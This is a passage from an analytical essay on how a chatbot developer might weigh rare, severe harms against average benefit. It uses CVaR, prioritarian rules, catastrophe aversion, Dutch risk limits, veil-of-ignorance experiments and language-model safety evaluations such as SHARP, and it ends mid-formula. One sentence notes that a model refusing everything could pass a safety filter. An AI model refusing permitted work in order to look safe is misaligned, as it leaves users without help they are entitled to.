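The same patterns exist among a million users. In each of these cases the expected number of victims is 100, victims end at 1 and everybody else ends at 51:

- Case P ruins 100 identified people for certain.
- Case Q gives every user an independent one-in-10,000 risk of ruin.
- Case R has a one-in-10,000 chance of ruining everyone, and otherwise harms nobody.

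Case P always has 100 victims, case Q usually has between 80 and 120, and case R has either none or a million. In the worst 1% of states, the expected number of victims is 100 in P, 127.6 in Q and 10,000 in R.

The next table shows scores with CVaR applied to users, to states or to neither, using a tail share of 1%. Version A would score 50.5 in every row.

| How the developer combines the outcomes | P | Q | R |
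|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over users and states | 50.995 | 50.995 | 50.995 |
| Average over users, then CVaR over states | 50.995 | 50.994 | 50.5 |
| CVaR over states for each user, then average over users | 50.995 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| CVaR over users in each state, then average over states | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.995 |
| Average over states for each user, then CVaR over users | 50.5 | 50.995 | 50.995 |

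A plain average gives the same result whether the developer averages over users or states first, so a utilitarian doesn't have to choose an order. Every other row separates the cases differently. Case R is the worst if the developer averages over users and then looks at the worst states, but it is among the best if the developer looks for the worst-off users within each state, because all users in R are equally well off in every state.

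People who measure the risk of banking systems or power grids face the same choice. Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, distinguish between adding up the units' losses before measuring risk and measuring each unit's risk before combining the results. They prefer to measure each unit first when the units' data are confidential or when the units should share risk fairly, and apply this method to disaster relief across several areas. For case Q, adding up first gives 50.994, because good outcomes among the million users nearly always offset the bad ones. Measuring each user's risk first gives 50.5, because other users' good outcomes can't offset a user's own ruin.

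The order also affects how much money a system needs in reserve. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two banks loses 100. A reserve of 100 covers their combined loss, but if each bank must hold its own reserve before the toss, they need 200 in total. *On Fairness of Systemic Risk Measures* (Biagini, Fouque and colleagues, 2019) studies a third arrangement, which fixes the total in advance and decides who receives it once the outcome is known. In this example, that total is 100. A compensation fund for chatbot users could work this way in case Q, where enough money for 150 victims would almost certainly suffice. In case R, the same fund would be either unnecessary or far too small.

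Measuring each user's risk first has the awkward effect of scoring P above Q. In the two-person table, if Bob is the certain victim, Ann's CVaR is 51 and his is 1, an average of 26. If the coin picks the victim, each has an even chance of ending at 1, so at a tail share of 1% both have a CVaR of 1. Assigning losses at random never improves a CVaR score, in line with the axiom of Blier-Wong and colleagues. That property may suit a bank regulator, but applied to people it ranks choosing the victims in advance above letting everyone share the risk.

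### A fair chance for Bob

Diamond had the opposite intuition, and in 1967 he used it against Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. Harsanyi's sum is the same whether Bob is certain to be ruined or a coin toss picks the victim. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives Bob a "fair shake". Mongin and Pivato explain that this preference conflicts with expected utility theory, under which a toss between two equally bad results is no better for society than either result.

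Harsanyi first replied that a social planner should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen objected that this begs the question, because Diamond's example puts those standards in doubt. Harsanyi also replied that Bob has already had his fair chance in the "great lottery of life", which decided who would be Ann and who would be Bob. But Simon Grant and colleagues later argued that lotteries over identities and lotteries over outcomes need not obey the same rules, so a chance in the first may not replace a chance in the second.

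The economist Mark Machina defended a preference like Diamond's with the example of a mother who has one present and two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them. Many people would agree with her. But after the draw, she is again about to give the present to a particular child, so if drawing lots was better than choosing, she seems to have the same reason to draw again.

Prioritarians can take either side, because they can apply the function f, which gives more weight to the worse off, after averaging over states or before:

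ex ante score = f(expected w₁) + … + f(expected wₙ)

ex post score = expected value of [f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ)]

Ex ante prioritarians judge people's prospects. If the coin picks the victim, Ann and Bob each have an expected well-being of 26, which ex ante prioritarians prefer to 51 for one and 1 for the other. Ex post prioritarians judge the results by applying f to every cell of the table separately. The three arrangements contain the same cells, so ex post prioritarians are indifferent among them.

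Making people's prospects more equal can make their outcomes less equal. Mongin and Pivato discuss an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, in which one option gives Ann 3 and Bob 1 for certain, while the other tosses a coin to give one of them 4 and the other nothing. The coin toss gives each an expected 2 but guarantees a more unequal result. Adler and Sanchirico prefer the first option and recommend focusing on how equal the outcomes are likely to be rather than on how equal people's prospects are.

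### Fleurbaey's rule

Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, also judges results, but takes each state as a whole instead of each cell. His rule finds the equally distributed equivalent of each state, which is the level that would be just as good if everybody had it, and averages these levels over the states. Mongin and Pivato list three requirements that lead to it:

- If one option has a better result than another in every state, it is better overall. Economists call this statewise dominance.
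- If chance plays no role, society respects a unanimous preference.
- If everyone always shares the same fate, society respects a unanimous preference.

If we replace everybody's level in each state with that state's equivalent, each state is as good as before, so by dominance the whole option is too. Everybody now has the same level as everybody else in each state, so the third requirement applies. Society must follow the preference they all share, which is for the option with the highest expected level.

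With the Atkinson function at γ = 3, the three prioritarian rules give these equivalents:

| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarian | 45.43 | 50.995 | 50.995 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 45.43 | 45.43 | 45.43 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 45.43 | 45.44 | 50.995 |

Fleurbaey's rule ranks version A, at 50.5, above P and Q but below R. Everyone fares equally within each state of case R, so the rule applies no penalty, however high γ is. Like the plain average, it would permit the launch until the chance of ruining all million users reached 1%. A developer who adopted this rule to protect rare victims would get no extra protection against a disaster that strikes everyone.

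The rule doesn't satisfy Diamond either, because it ranks the coin that picks a victim no higher than the certain ruin of Bob. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise that scores the whole table under several sets of weights and keeps the lowest result. Mongin and Pivato illustrate this with four sets of weights, which give the shared fate a score of 26, the coin that picks a victim 21 and the certain ruin of Bob 16. This ranking agrees with Diamond about the coin and with Fleurbaey about the shared fate, but it is unclear how to choose the weights.

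### When everyone prefers the risk

Suppose the developer knows that version B will ruin exactly a hundred users, but nobody can tell which ones. Each user then has an expected well-being of 50.995 under version B and 50.5 under version A. If they judge by expected well-being, all one million users prefer B. An ex post prioritarian with a γ of 3 rejects B, which overrides the preference of everyone she wants to protect.

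Defenders of the ex ante view can ask for whose sake she does this. Before the launch, no user has a complaint against B, because each would rather take the risk than give up half a point to avoid it. Norcross's drivers accept the same kind of risk when they go out to buy painkillers, and few of us would stop them.

The best answer comes from statewise dominance. The developer can imagine receiving a list of the hundred names. Whoever is on it, the result is 999,900 people at 51 and a hundred at 1, and an ex post prioritarian who thinks this is worse than version A would refuse to launch. If she would refuse whichever list she read, not having the list is a poor reason to go ahead. The users agree only because they don't have the list either, and they would stop agreeing once somebody published the names.

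This answer assumes that we can identify the final results. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, who point out that what counts as a result in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, a user at 1 may recover or get worse. A planner who judges results may therefore switch back and forth between the same two options as the description becomes more detailed.

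For a chatbot, though, unanimity is a weaker argument than it first appears, because it depends on how much the developer knows about who is at risk. Suppose an analyst discovers that all the victims will come from 5,000 users with a particular medical history. Their risk is 2%, their expected well-being under B is 50, and they now prefer version A. The update's effects are the same as before, but users no longer unanimously prefer it. If unanimity were enough to justify a launch, a developer would have a reason not to study who is vulnerable.

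Users may also all prefer B because each wrongly believes the victims will be other people. Users who believe this prefer B however severe the ruin is, but their beliefs cannot all be true. Mongin calls agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs "spurious unanimity". The ex ante argument is strongest when users understand the risk and nobody could find out who is more exposed.

### Equal risks and large catastrophes

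Neither side of this dispute has a special objection to ruining everyone at once. Rheinberger and Treich define one risk as more catastrophic than another if the expected number of deaths is the same but the possible numbers are more spread out. By this definition, R is more catastrophic than Q, and Q more than P. A person who prefers the less catastrophic risk is catastrophe averse. Rheinberger and Treich show that the utilitarian rule and both prioritarian formulas above are neutral, while Fleurbaey's rule favors the more catastrophic risk.

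Intuitions vary with the example. The US President and Vice President don't travel together, so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling thought that a family of four who had to choose among four planes, one of which had an unknown defect, should all take the same plane. Each person's risk is the same however they split up, and flying together almost removes the chance that some will have to mourn the others.

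Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for equal individual risks conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Suppose Ann has a 20% risk of dying and Bob has none, so the expected number of deaths is 0.2. If each instead has an independent 10% risk, the expected number is still 0.2, but the chance that both die rises from 0 to 1%, and the chance that nobody dies rises from 80% to 81%. Equalizing the risks makes both extremes more likely, so anyone who always prefers equal risks must accept a higher chance of many deaths at once. Moving from case P to case Q has the same effect on a million users.

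The proof assumes independent risks. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend it to risks that depend on each other, and derive conditions under which more correlation between two risks makes the combination more catastrophic. Dependence can also remove the conflict. A lottery that draws exactly a hundred victims gives every user the same one-in-10,000 risk as case Q, but never harms more than a hundred users. Case R also gives every user that risk, but with the largest catastrophe possible.

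One argument for a developer to be catastrophe averse comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that losing 200 million people would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. One reason could be that a large enough disaster also destroys the courts, insurers and hospitals that would otherwise help the victims. But this reason only means that the users in case R would end below 1, and a plain average already counts that if the scores are correct.

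Someone who objects to the concentration itself needs a different rule. One option is to apply a concave function to the population's average in each state before averaging over states. Taking CVaR over states, as in the earlier table, works similarly. The drawback, as Rheinberger and Treich point out, is that with such a rule, people whom the choice doesn't affect can change the ranking. Most of the surveys they review suggest that the public isn't catastrophe averse.

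### Two limits instead of one score

Regulators of dangerous industries often set two separate limits. One caps the risk to any individual, and the other restricts how often accidents of a given size may happen. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes the version that the Netherlands developed for sites such as chemical plants. Where there are homes or schools, a person who stayed there permanently and unprotected may have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident at the site. The second limit is a line on an FN diagram, which plots the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least n people against n:

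yearly probability of n or more deaths ≤ 0.001 / n²

The yearly probability of an accident with ten or more deaths may be at most one in 100,000, and that of an accident with a hundred or more deaths at most one in 10 million. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's review *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found that European practice had converged on roughly these two limits. The limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. Without the square, it would need to be only ten times rarer, and the limit would be neutral towards catastrophes.

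If we count ruin as death, all three cases far exceed the Dutch limits. Looser limits show why it is useful to have two. A cap of one in 1,000 on each user's risk rules out case P, whose victims face certain ruin. A cap of one in a million on the chance of 1,000 or more victims rules out case R, while case Q is within both caps.

A single score for the total cannot do this. Dutch flood experts proposed limiting the expected number of deaths plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies. This gives 100 for P, 130 for Q and about 30,100 for R. The rule penalizes R heavily, but it ranks P best, because the score doesn't depend on who the victims are.

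The Dutch individual limit was binding, but NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet* describes the FN line as a guide value, which left municipalities some discretion. The law that took effect in January 2024 keeps the individual limit but no longer prescribes the FN curve, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020). Authorities instead map the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people inside buildings, though they must still take into account the chance that an accident kills ten or more people.

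Both kinds of limit have critics. Viscusi argues in *Risk Equity* that caps on individual risk are inefficient, and that regulators would save more lives by equalizing the cost per life saved across policies. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits lack a good theoretical basis. They cite a proof by Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander that following an FN line amounts to a minimax rule, which judges a site by the one point where its curve is worst relative to the line. Under that rule, a safety measure that makes every other kind of accident rarer would not improve the site's result.

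### One model for everyone

A low individual risk can add up to a large total harm. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a one-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. On average, a thousand such cars cause one death in a hundred years, while 10 million cause a hundred deaths every year at the same risk per car. If the failures are independent, the 10 million cars resemble case Q, and the yearly number of deaths is fairly predictable.

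A popular chatbot is closer to case R. If a million people consult a thousand different counselors, one counselor's mistaken belief reaches about a thousand of them. If they all use the same model, a flaw in an update can simultaneously reach everyone who triggers it. Few flaws would ruin every user, but a flaw can match case R by ruining only a small fraction of them. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that ruins one user in a hundred. The expected number of victims is again 100, and the expected number in the worst 1% of states is 10,000, the same as in case R.

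Testing the update on more people reduces this risk only if the flaw can appear during the test. A developer can learn a lot about differences between users from a million trial conversations in one week, but those conversations are a single observation of that week's conditions. A flaw that depends on a later news event, or on a new way of using the product, would not appear in any of them.

The developer can also limit how many people a flaw reaches by releasing the update to 1% of users first. If the flaw is there and the developer notices it before releasing the update more widely, the expected number of victims falls from 10,000 to 100. This works only when the harm becomes visible before the update reaches more users.

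## What people choose when asked to trade the average against the worst-off

Most rules that protect the worst-off contain a number that no theorem determines, such as the degree of priority γ, the tail share α or a cap on each user's risk. A developer could estimate that number from people's choices. Since the 1980s, researchers have run experiments on what people choose when helping whoever ends up worst off lowers the average.

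### A floor under the average

Rawls expected people who didn't know their own place in society to agree unanimously on maximin. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested both parts of that prediction. In the basic design, five students learned four ways of choosing between income distributions:

- make the lowest income as high as possible (maximin)
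- make the average income as high as possible
- maximize the average, but guarantee everyone a minimum income
- maximize the average, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

The students discussed the principles for at least five minutes and voted by secret ballot. If they all agreed, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted the group's principle, drew each student's income from it at random, and paid them accordingly.

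*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) combines the early groups with later ones from the United States, Canada and Poland. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about 78% chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, ten chose the plain average, and one chose maximin. Students said they didn't want anyone to starve but worried that a high minimum would discourage work. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa ran the Polish experiments, and their *Principles of Distributive Justice* (1991) reports the same order in individual rankings, with the guaranteed minimum at the top and maximin at the bottom.

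The groups agreed much less about how high the minimum should be. They set it anywhere from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, though more than half chose between $10,000 and $14,000. Groups whose members favored redistribution set it higher, and so did Polish groups. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried removing every mention of justice, and presenting the payments as deductions from a $40 credit. Neither change significantly affected the minimum, but each comparison involved only a handful of groups, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

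For the chatbot, the students' favorite rule would pick the version with the highest average among those that leave no user below a floor. Any floor above 1 and up to 50.5 excludes version B, so the developer would choose version A without having to decide exactly where to set the floor. With a floor of 40, the rule would also allow an update that left one user at 50.49 and raised everyone else to 90.5, but maximin would block it.

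However, the students never considered a harm as rare as version B's. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger et al., 2026) describes the original distributions as having five income classes, the smallest of which contained 5% of the population. That is 500 times the share that version B ruins. Among a million users, somebody will probably fall below any reasonable floor whichever version the developer launches, so no version would qualify. The experiments don't show what people would want in that case.

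Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents. In their main comparison, 29 of 33 AI groups chose the guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. Three AI groups failed to agree, compared with seven human groups, but this is weak evidence that AI agents reach consensus more easily, because the only human groups that failed to agree in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's book were seven Polish ones whose discussions the experimenters had stopped after five minutes. The AI results also varied by model, with 14 of 33 groups choosing maximin when they used Chinese language models and only four when they used American ones. A developer who used AI agents as a cheap substitute for a public survey could therefore get different answers depending on the model.

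### Choosing for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people directly to choose a principle for an AI. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analyzed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had many more trees than others. Participants could tell the assistant to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields. Some chose before they knew which field they would get, and others chose afterwards.

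Weidinger and colleagues call the second instruction prioritarian, but they define it as maximizing the lowest outcome, which makes it closer to maximin. In the first study, the odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high behind the veil of ignorance. That study was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies, one of them a video game in which participants harvested the trees themselves, found odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. A ratio of 2.6 would raise the chance of choosing to help the worst-off from 50% to 72%.

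The last two studies changed one detail each. In the first three, participants believed the other players were human, but they were computer programs. When the researchers told participants this in advance, the veil still had an effect, with a ratio of 4.5, even though there was nobody else to be fair to. When they replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", the effect was no longer statistically significant, although participants could still see bar charts of who would get what. The words "most disadvantaged" may therefore have caused part of the effect.

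To see whether the choices held, the researchers assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The informative answers came from people who had benefited from their chosen principle but would now lose by it. In the second study, among such people who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% behind the veil and 33% for those who had known their position.

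Weidinger and colleagues conclude that choices behind the veil are more stable, but everyone counted in the 66% and 30% figures had started in a poor field. Those who knew this when they chose had a selfish reason to ask for help, so many would naturally drop the principle once it no longer benefited them. The veil may have made people more committed to fairness, or may only have kept selfish choosers from picking the fair-sounding option. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But participants explained their choices after making them and may have been justifying them, so their explanations don't settle the question.

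Some other experiments point in the same direction. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) summarizes research on whether people decide differently before they know their role. Where studies find a difference, people tend to choose more generously without that knowledge, but several studies find mixed effects or none.

Most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil told the assistant to help the worst-off, while only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups chose maximin. The studies differed in their participants, tasks and options. Unlike Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, Weidinger and colleagues' tree harvesters could not choose a high average with a guaranteed minimum, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest adding such a principle in future work. Someone who wants to prevent disaster may pick maximin only because the alternative has no protection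 against it.

### Turning choices into a value of γ

In the income surveys that Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite, the average γ in the Atkinson rule is above 2.22, the value at which the running example switches to version A. People's choices in laboratory experiments are more divided.

*Justice, What Money Can Buy*, by Teng, Wang and Yang, used a task designed by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch. A participant divides money between two players without knowing which of them she will be. At one extreme, one player gets 240 units and the other gets nothing. Every 20 units she takes from the richer player add only 10 to the poorer one, until both have 80.

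We can work out which division the Atkinson rule would choose at each γ. The square-root rule (γ = 0.5) chooses 160 and 40, the logarithm (γ = 1) chooses 120 and 60, and a γ of 2.22 chooses 100 and 70. The equal division becomes best only after the point where

2 × 80^(1−γ) = 100^(1−γ) + 70^(1−γ)

which is at γ ≈ 3.9. In Teng and colleagues' basic version, 10 of 70 students (14%) chose the equal division, so their choices imply a γ well above 2.22. Schildberg-Hörisch had found almost the same share, 13.7%. Anyone who chose 120 and 60, or a less equal division, has a γ below about 1.3 and would prefer version B. The division into 100 and 70 fits any γ from 1.3 to 3.9, so it doesn't reveal which version a person would choose.

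These values describe attitudes to small sums of money, since 240 units were worth less than three US dollars. They may also reflect caution more than concern for others. When Teng and colleagues ran the task with no second person to pay, the choices did not differ significantly. Schildberg-Hörisch, by contrast, had found that people gave the worst-off more priority when another person's payment depended on their choice.

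Teng and colleagues then made being poor a much greater disadvantage. After dividing the money, participants earned more by moving sliders on a screen to an exact position, and anyone with fewer than 75 units had to do this without seeing the numbers. Only the equal division let both players see them. The share choosing it rose to 54% (33 of 61).

The plain average now favors the equal division too, so this is weaker support for maximin than it appears. Seeing the numbers helped people complete about seven more sliders, worth about 220 units. A participant who chose the equal division gave up 40 units on average in the first stage and gained about 110 in the second. For 22 of the 33 who chose it, the equal division was also the best choice for themselves, given how much risk they were willing to take. The result therefore supports the utilitarian's advice to correct the severity scale, because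 the average may protect the worst-off without any extra weight once the score includes everything they lose.

### Risks that seem larger or smaller than they are

People choosing between policies also have to judge probabilities, and they often misjudge small ones. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) uses this to explain why policies with the same expected harm can seem so different. In their model, people replace each probability p with a weight w(p), which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. The perceived harm of a policy is the sum of these weights over everyone affected.

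Suppose one person out of a hundred must suffer some harm. The policymaker can pick Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, or let more people share the risk. A formula by the economist Drazen Prelec gives weights of the right shape:

w(p) = e^(−(−log p)^a)

With a = 0.65, the four policies compare as follows:

| Who shares the risk | Chance for each | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bob alone | 100% | 1.00 |
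| Bob and Chloe | 50% | 0.91 |
| Three people | 33.3% | 1.04 |
| All one hundred | 1% | 6.73 |

The coin toss seems least harmful because no one is certain to be harmed and few people have to worry. Heidari and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model always has this form, with the risk concentrated on a few people but certain for none of them. They see the same pattern in the US military draft. Men were once liable from 18 to 26 without knowing whether they would be called up. A later system called up men first in the year they were 20, which put more of the risk on fewer people. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, because knowing which year is dangerous also helps a man plan the rest of his life, and that benefit doesn't depend on misjudging risk.

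This kind of weighting can reverse the choice between the two chatbot versions. If users regard 51 as normal, they prefer version A when a one-in-10,000 risk gets a weight above about 0.01. A small difference in how people perceive the risk can therefore change the result. With a = 0.65, the weight is 0.0145 and they prefer A, but with a = 0.7, it is 0.0088 and they prefer B.

People don't always exaggerate small risks. Beckers and colleagues note that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who first described the effect, thought people either neglect very unlikely events or give them too much weight. Beckers and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience and too much when they read a description. Fear can also cause harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and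 more people died as a result.

A chatbot user could make both errors, treating the chance of ruin as zero after hundreds of ordinary conversations and greatly overestimating it after reading about one death. People would probably oppose version B more in a survey that describes it in a paragraph than their everyday use of the product would lead us to expect.

Heidari and colleagues' model adds up each person's perceived risk, so it gives the same score to a million users facing independent one-in-10,000 risks of ruin and to a one-in-10,000 chance that all million are ruined together. It therefore can't represent catastrophe aversion, but most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed found no such aversion in the public. If those surveys are right, the Dutch FN line was stricter about large accidents than the public would have been. Experiments behind a veil of ignorance can't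 easily test for catastrophe aversion, because a participant who thinks only of her own prospects faces the same risk whether the harms are independent or simultaneous. Survey answers may also be inconsistent, since Keeney proved that a preference for equal individual risks conflicts with catastrophe aversion when the risks are independent.

### Does agreement make a rule right?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think their results have moral weight because a group that doesn't know who will get what has to consider everyone, while philosophers who reason alone cannot escape their own perspective. They found that the students' backgrounds did not predict which principle a group chose. But almost four out of five groups chose the same principle, which left little variation to predict, and all the participants were university students.

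The vote is also weaker evidence against Harsanyi than it seems, because he wanted to maximize average utility and the students voted on average income. A dollar usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so a guaranteed minimum income may be what maximizes average well-being. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a utilitarian who cares about poverty from someone who gives the worst-off extra weight. To separate the two, a survey about rare chatbot harms would need to state outcomes in well-being, or in losses that people have already rated for severity.

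Even a perfect survey of what people accept wouldn't establish what a developer ought to do. Deck and colleagues warn against that inference, and Weidinger and colleagues agree that their evidence can inform the choice of a principle but cannot settle it. The veil of ignorance removes bias from self-interest, but it doesn't correct how people perceive small probabilities, and their choices still depend on which options the researchers offer and how they describe them. If users accept version B under a neutral label but reject it when the label mentions the most disadvantaged, the developer learns that wording matters and still needs an argument for which answer to follow.

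## Evaluations of language models by average, by tail and by sample size

How much the choice of rule matters depends on the test results. If the model with the best average also does best in its worst cases, the average and CVaR pick the same model. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored eleven language models both ways and concluded that averages hide the worst behavior, but their figures give that conclusion little support.

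### How SHARP scores a reply

The eleven models date from 2024 and 2025 and include versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama. Each gave one reply to each of 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) then graded every reply without knowing which model had written it. They graded four dimensions of harm: bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethics, and epistemic reliability, which means whether the reply's claims are sound. SHARP turns these grades into a score for each model in five steps:

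1. Each judge's grades on a dimension become a number between 0 (harmless) and 1.
2. A formula merges the three judges' numbers, leaning towards the harshest. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, the result is 0.78, while the average would be 0.33.
3. The four dimensions, h₁ to h₄, combine into one harm score, H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄).
4. A logarithm stretches the top of the scale: risk = −log(1 − H). A harm score of 0.9 becomes a risk of 2.3, and 0.99 becomes 4.6.
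5. For each model, SHARP reports the average risk over all 901 prompts and the CVaR, which is the average over the worst 5%, or about 45 prompts.

SHARP's second step applies the Kolm–Pollak formula, with θ = 5, to judges instead of people. Its fourth step averages the logarithm of 1 − H, which is the Atkinson rule with γ = 1 if 1 − H measures how safe a reply is. SHARP therefore compares CVaR with a mildly prioritarian average, which is more protective than a plain average.

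The third step is open to question. A reply that scores 0.5 on all four dimensions gets a risk of 2.8, which is worse than the 2.3 for a reply that scores 0.9 on one dimension and 0 on the rest. That makes sense if the four grades measure separate harms. But the average correlation between the grades is 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model, so one biased sentence may count several times. Abhishek and colleagues point out that the correlations are much lower among the worst 5% of prompts. This is weak evidence of separate harms, because selecting the prompts with the highest combined score tends to lower the correlations anyway.

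### Two rankings that nearly agree

The results, sorted by average risk, are as follows:

| Model | Average risk | CVaR (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 |
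| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

Sorting by CVaR instead changes the order of only two neighbors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their averages are 0.45 and 0.46 and their CVaRs 3.78 and 3.50. Even this swap may be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two CVaRs run from 3.30 to 4.25 and from 3.15 to 3.83. (Overlapping intervals don't prove that the models are equal, because both answered the same prompts.)

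Abhishek and colleagues write that the averages span "a comparatively narrow range". That is true of the absolute differences, but the highest average is 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest. They also write that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no pair in the table does. Wherever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its average is at least 2.8 times as high.

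Their example of a "decision flip" has the same problem. It compares gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek Chat, whose averages are fairly similar and whose CVaRs differ by 0.45. But gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth on both measures, so the decision doesn't flip, and the confidence interval for the difference between their CVaRs includes zero.

The two rankings agree partly because the tail already makes up much of the average. The worst 5% of prompts account for just over half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's average risk and about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. SHARP's prompts are meant to provoke bad replies, so serious failures are common enough to show up in any summary. In version B of the running example, by contrast, the harm to the hundred lowers the average by only 0.005 points.

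Replacing CVaR with the average changes the ranking by the equivalent of one swap between adjacent models, and so does changing the tail share from 5% to 10% or 2.5%. Leaving out either the Claude or the Gemini judge changes it by the equivalent of three swaps. Both judges were also among the eleven models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest. A developer using SHARP should therefore be more concerned about the choice of judges than about whether to average the scores.

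In other data, replacing the average can change the ranking a great deal. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) ranked search and recommendation systems by leximin instead of by average performance. One system fell from 6th place to 36th, and another rose from 31st to 9th. Leximin departs from the average much more drastically than CVaR at 5% does, because a single odd query can decide the order. Maximin hardly worked. In one task 83% of the systems tied, because most systems fail completely on some query.

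SHARP may be more useful as a filter. Abhishek and colleagues suggest setting a limit on CVaR and excluding every model above it, however good its average. They can statistically distinguish 44 of the 55 pairs of models, enough to sort the models into rough tiers. Such a filter also needs a test of usefulness, because a refusal can count as safe and a model that refused everything could easily pass.

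### The same advice for different users

SHARP's worst 5% is a share of prompts rather than people, and each prompt counts once no matter how many users would send it. CVaR's guarantee to every large group of users therefore doesn't apply. The judges also grade each reply without knowing who asked, although the same reply can be safe for one person and dangerous for another.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put 48 common questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A high-vulnerability client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then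 for each client.

For a generic user, the answers scored about 5, which the scale labels "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For clients with medium vulnerability, scores were about a point lower than for a generic user on health questions and almost the same on financial ones. For clients with low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6. The pattern held for all three models.

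An average over users would barely change if a small group got worse answers. Suppose 5% of users are highly vulnerable and get answers that score 3, while everyone else gets answers that score 5. The average is 4.9, but the CVaR at 5%, which is the average over the worst-scoring 5%, is 3. A test has to record who receives each answer before any aggregation rule can give extra weight to the users the model serves badly.

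People often tell a chatbot something about themselves, which could help it adapt, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The choice of facts made no significant difference. A hundred chatbot users per topic ranked facts by how likely they would be to mention them, professionals ranked facts by how much they matter for safe advice, and the two top-five lists mostly overlapped. The remaining gap therefore doesn't seem to come from users mentioning the wrong things, although what people say they would disclose may differ from what they type.

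The size of the gap is uncertain, because nobody checked the judge against doctors or financial advisers. A judge that reads a long list of someone's troubles may lower its rating regardless of the answer. Researchers could test this by having experts rate a sample of the same answers with and without the profiles.

### Giving test questions different weights

Most benchmarks count every question equally. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out how much each question should count if AI companies will try to raise whatever score the benchmark publishes. In their model, a benchmark designer chooses the weights, and a company then puts its effort where it raises the score most cheaply. The designer wants the resulting improvements to do as much good as possible after costs. With a single question, the best weight is

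v = w × x / (x + rs)

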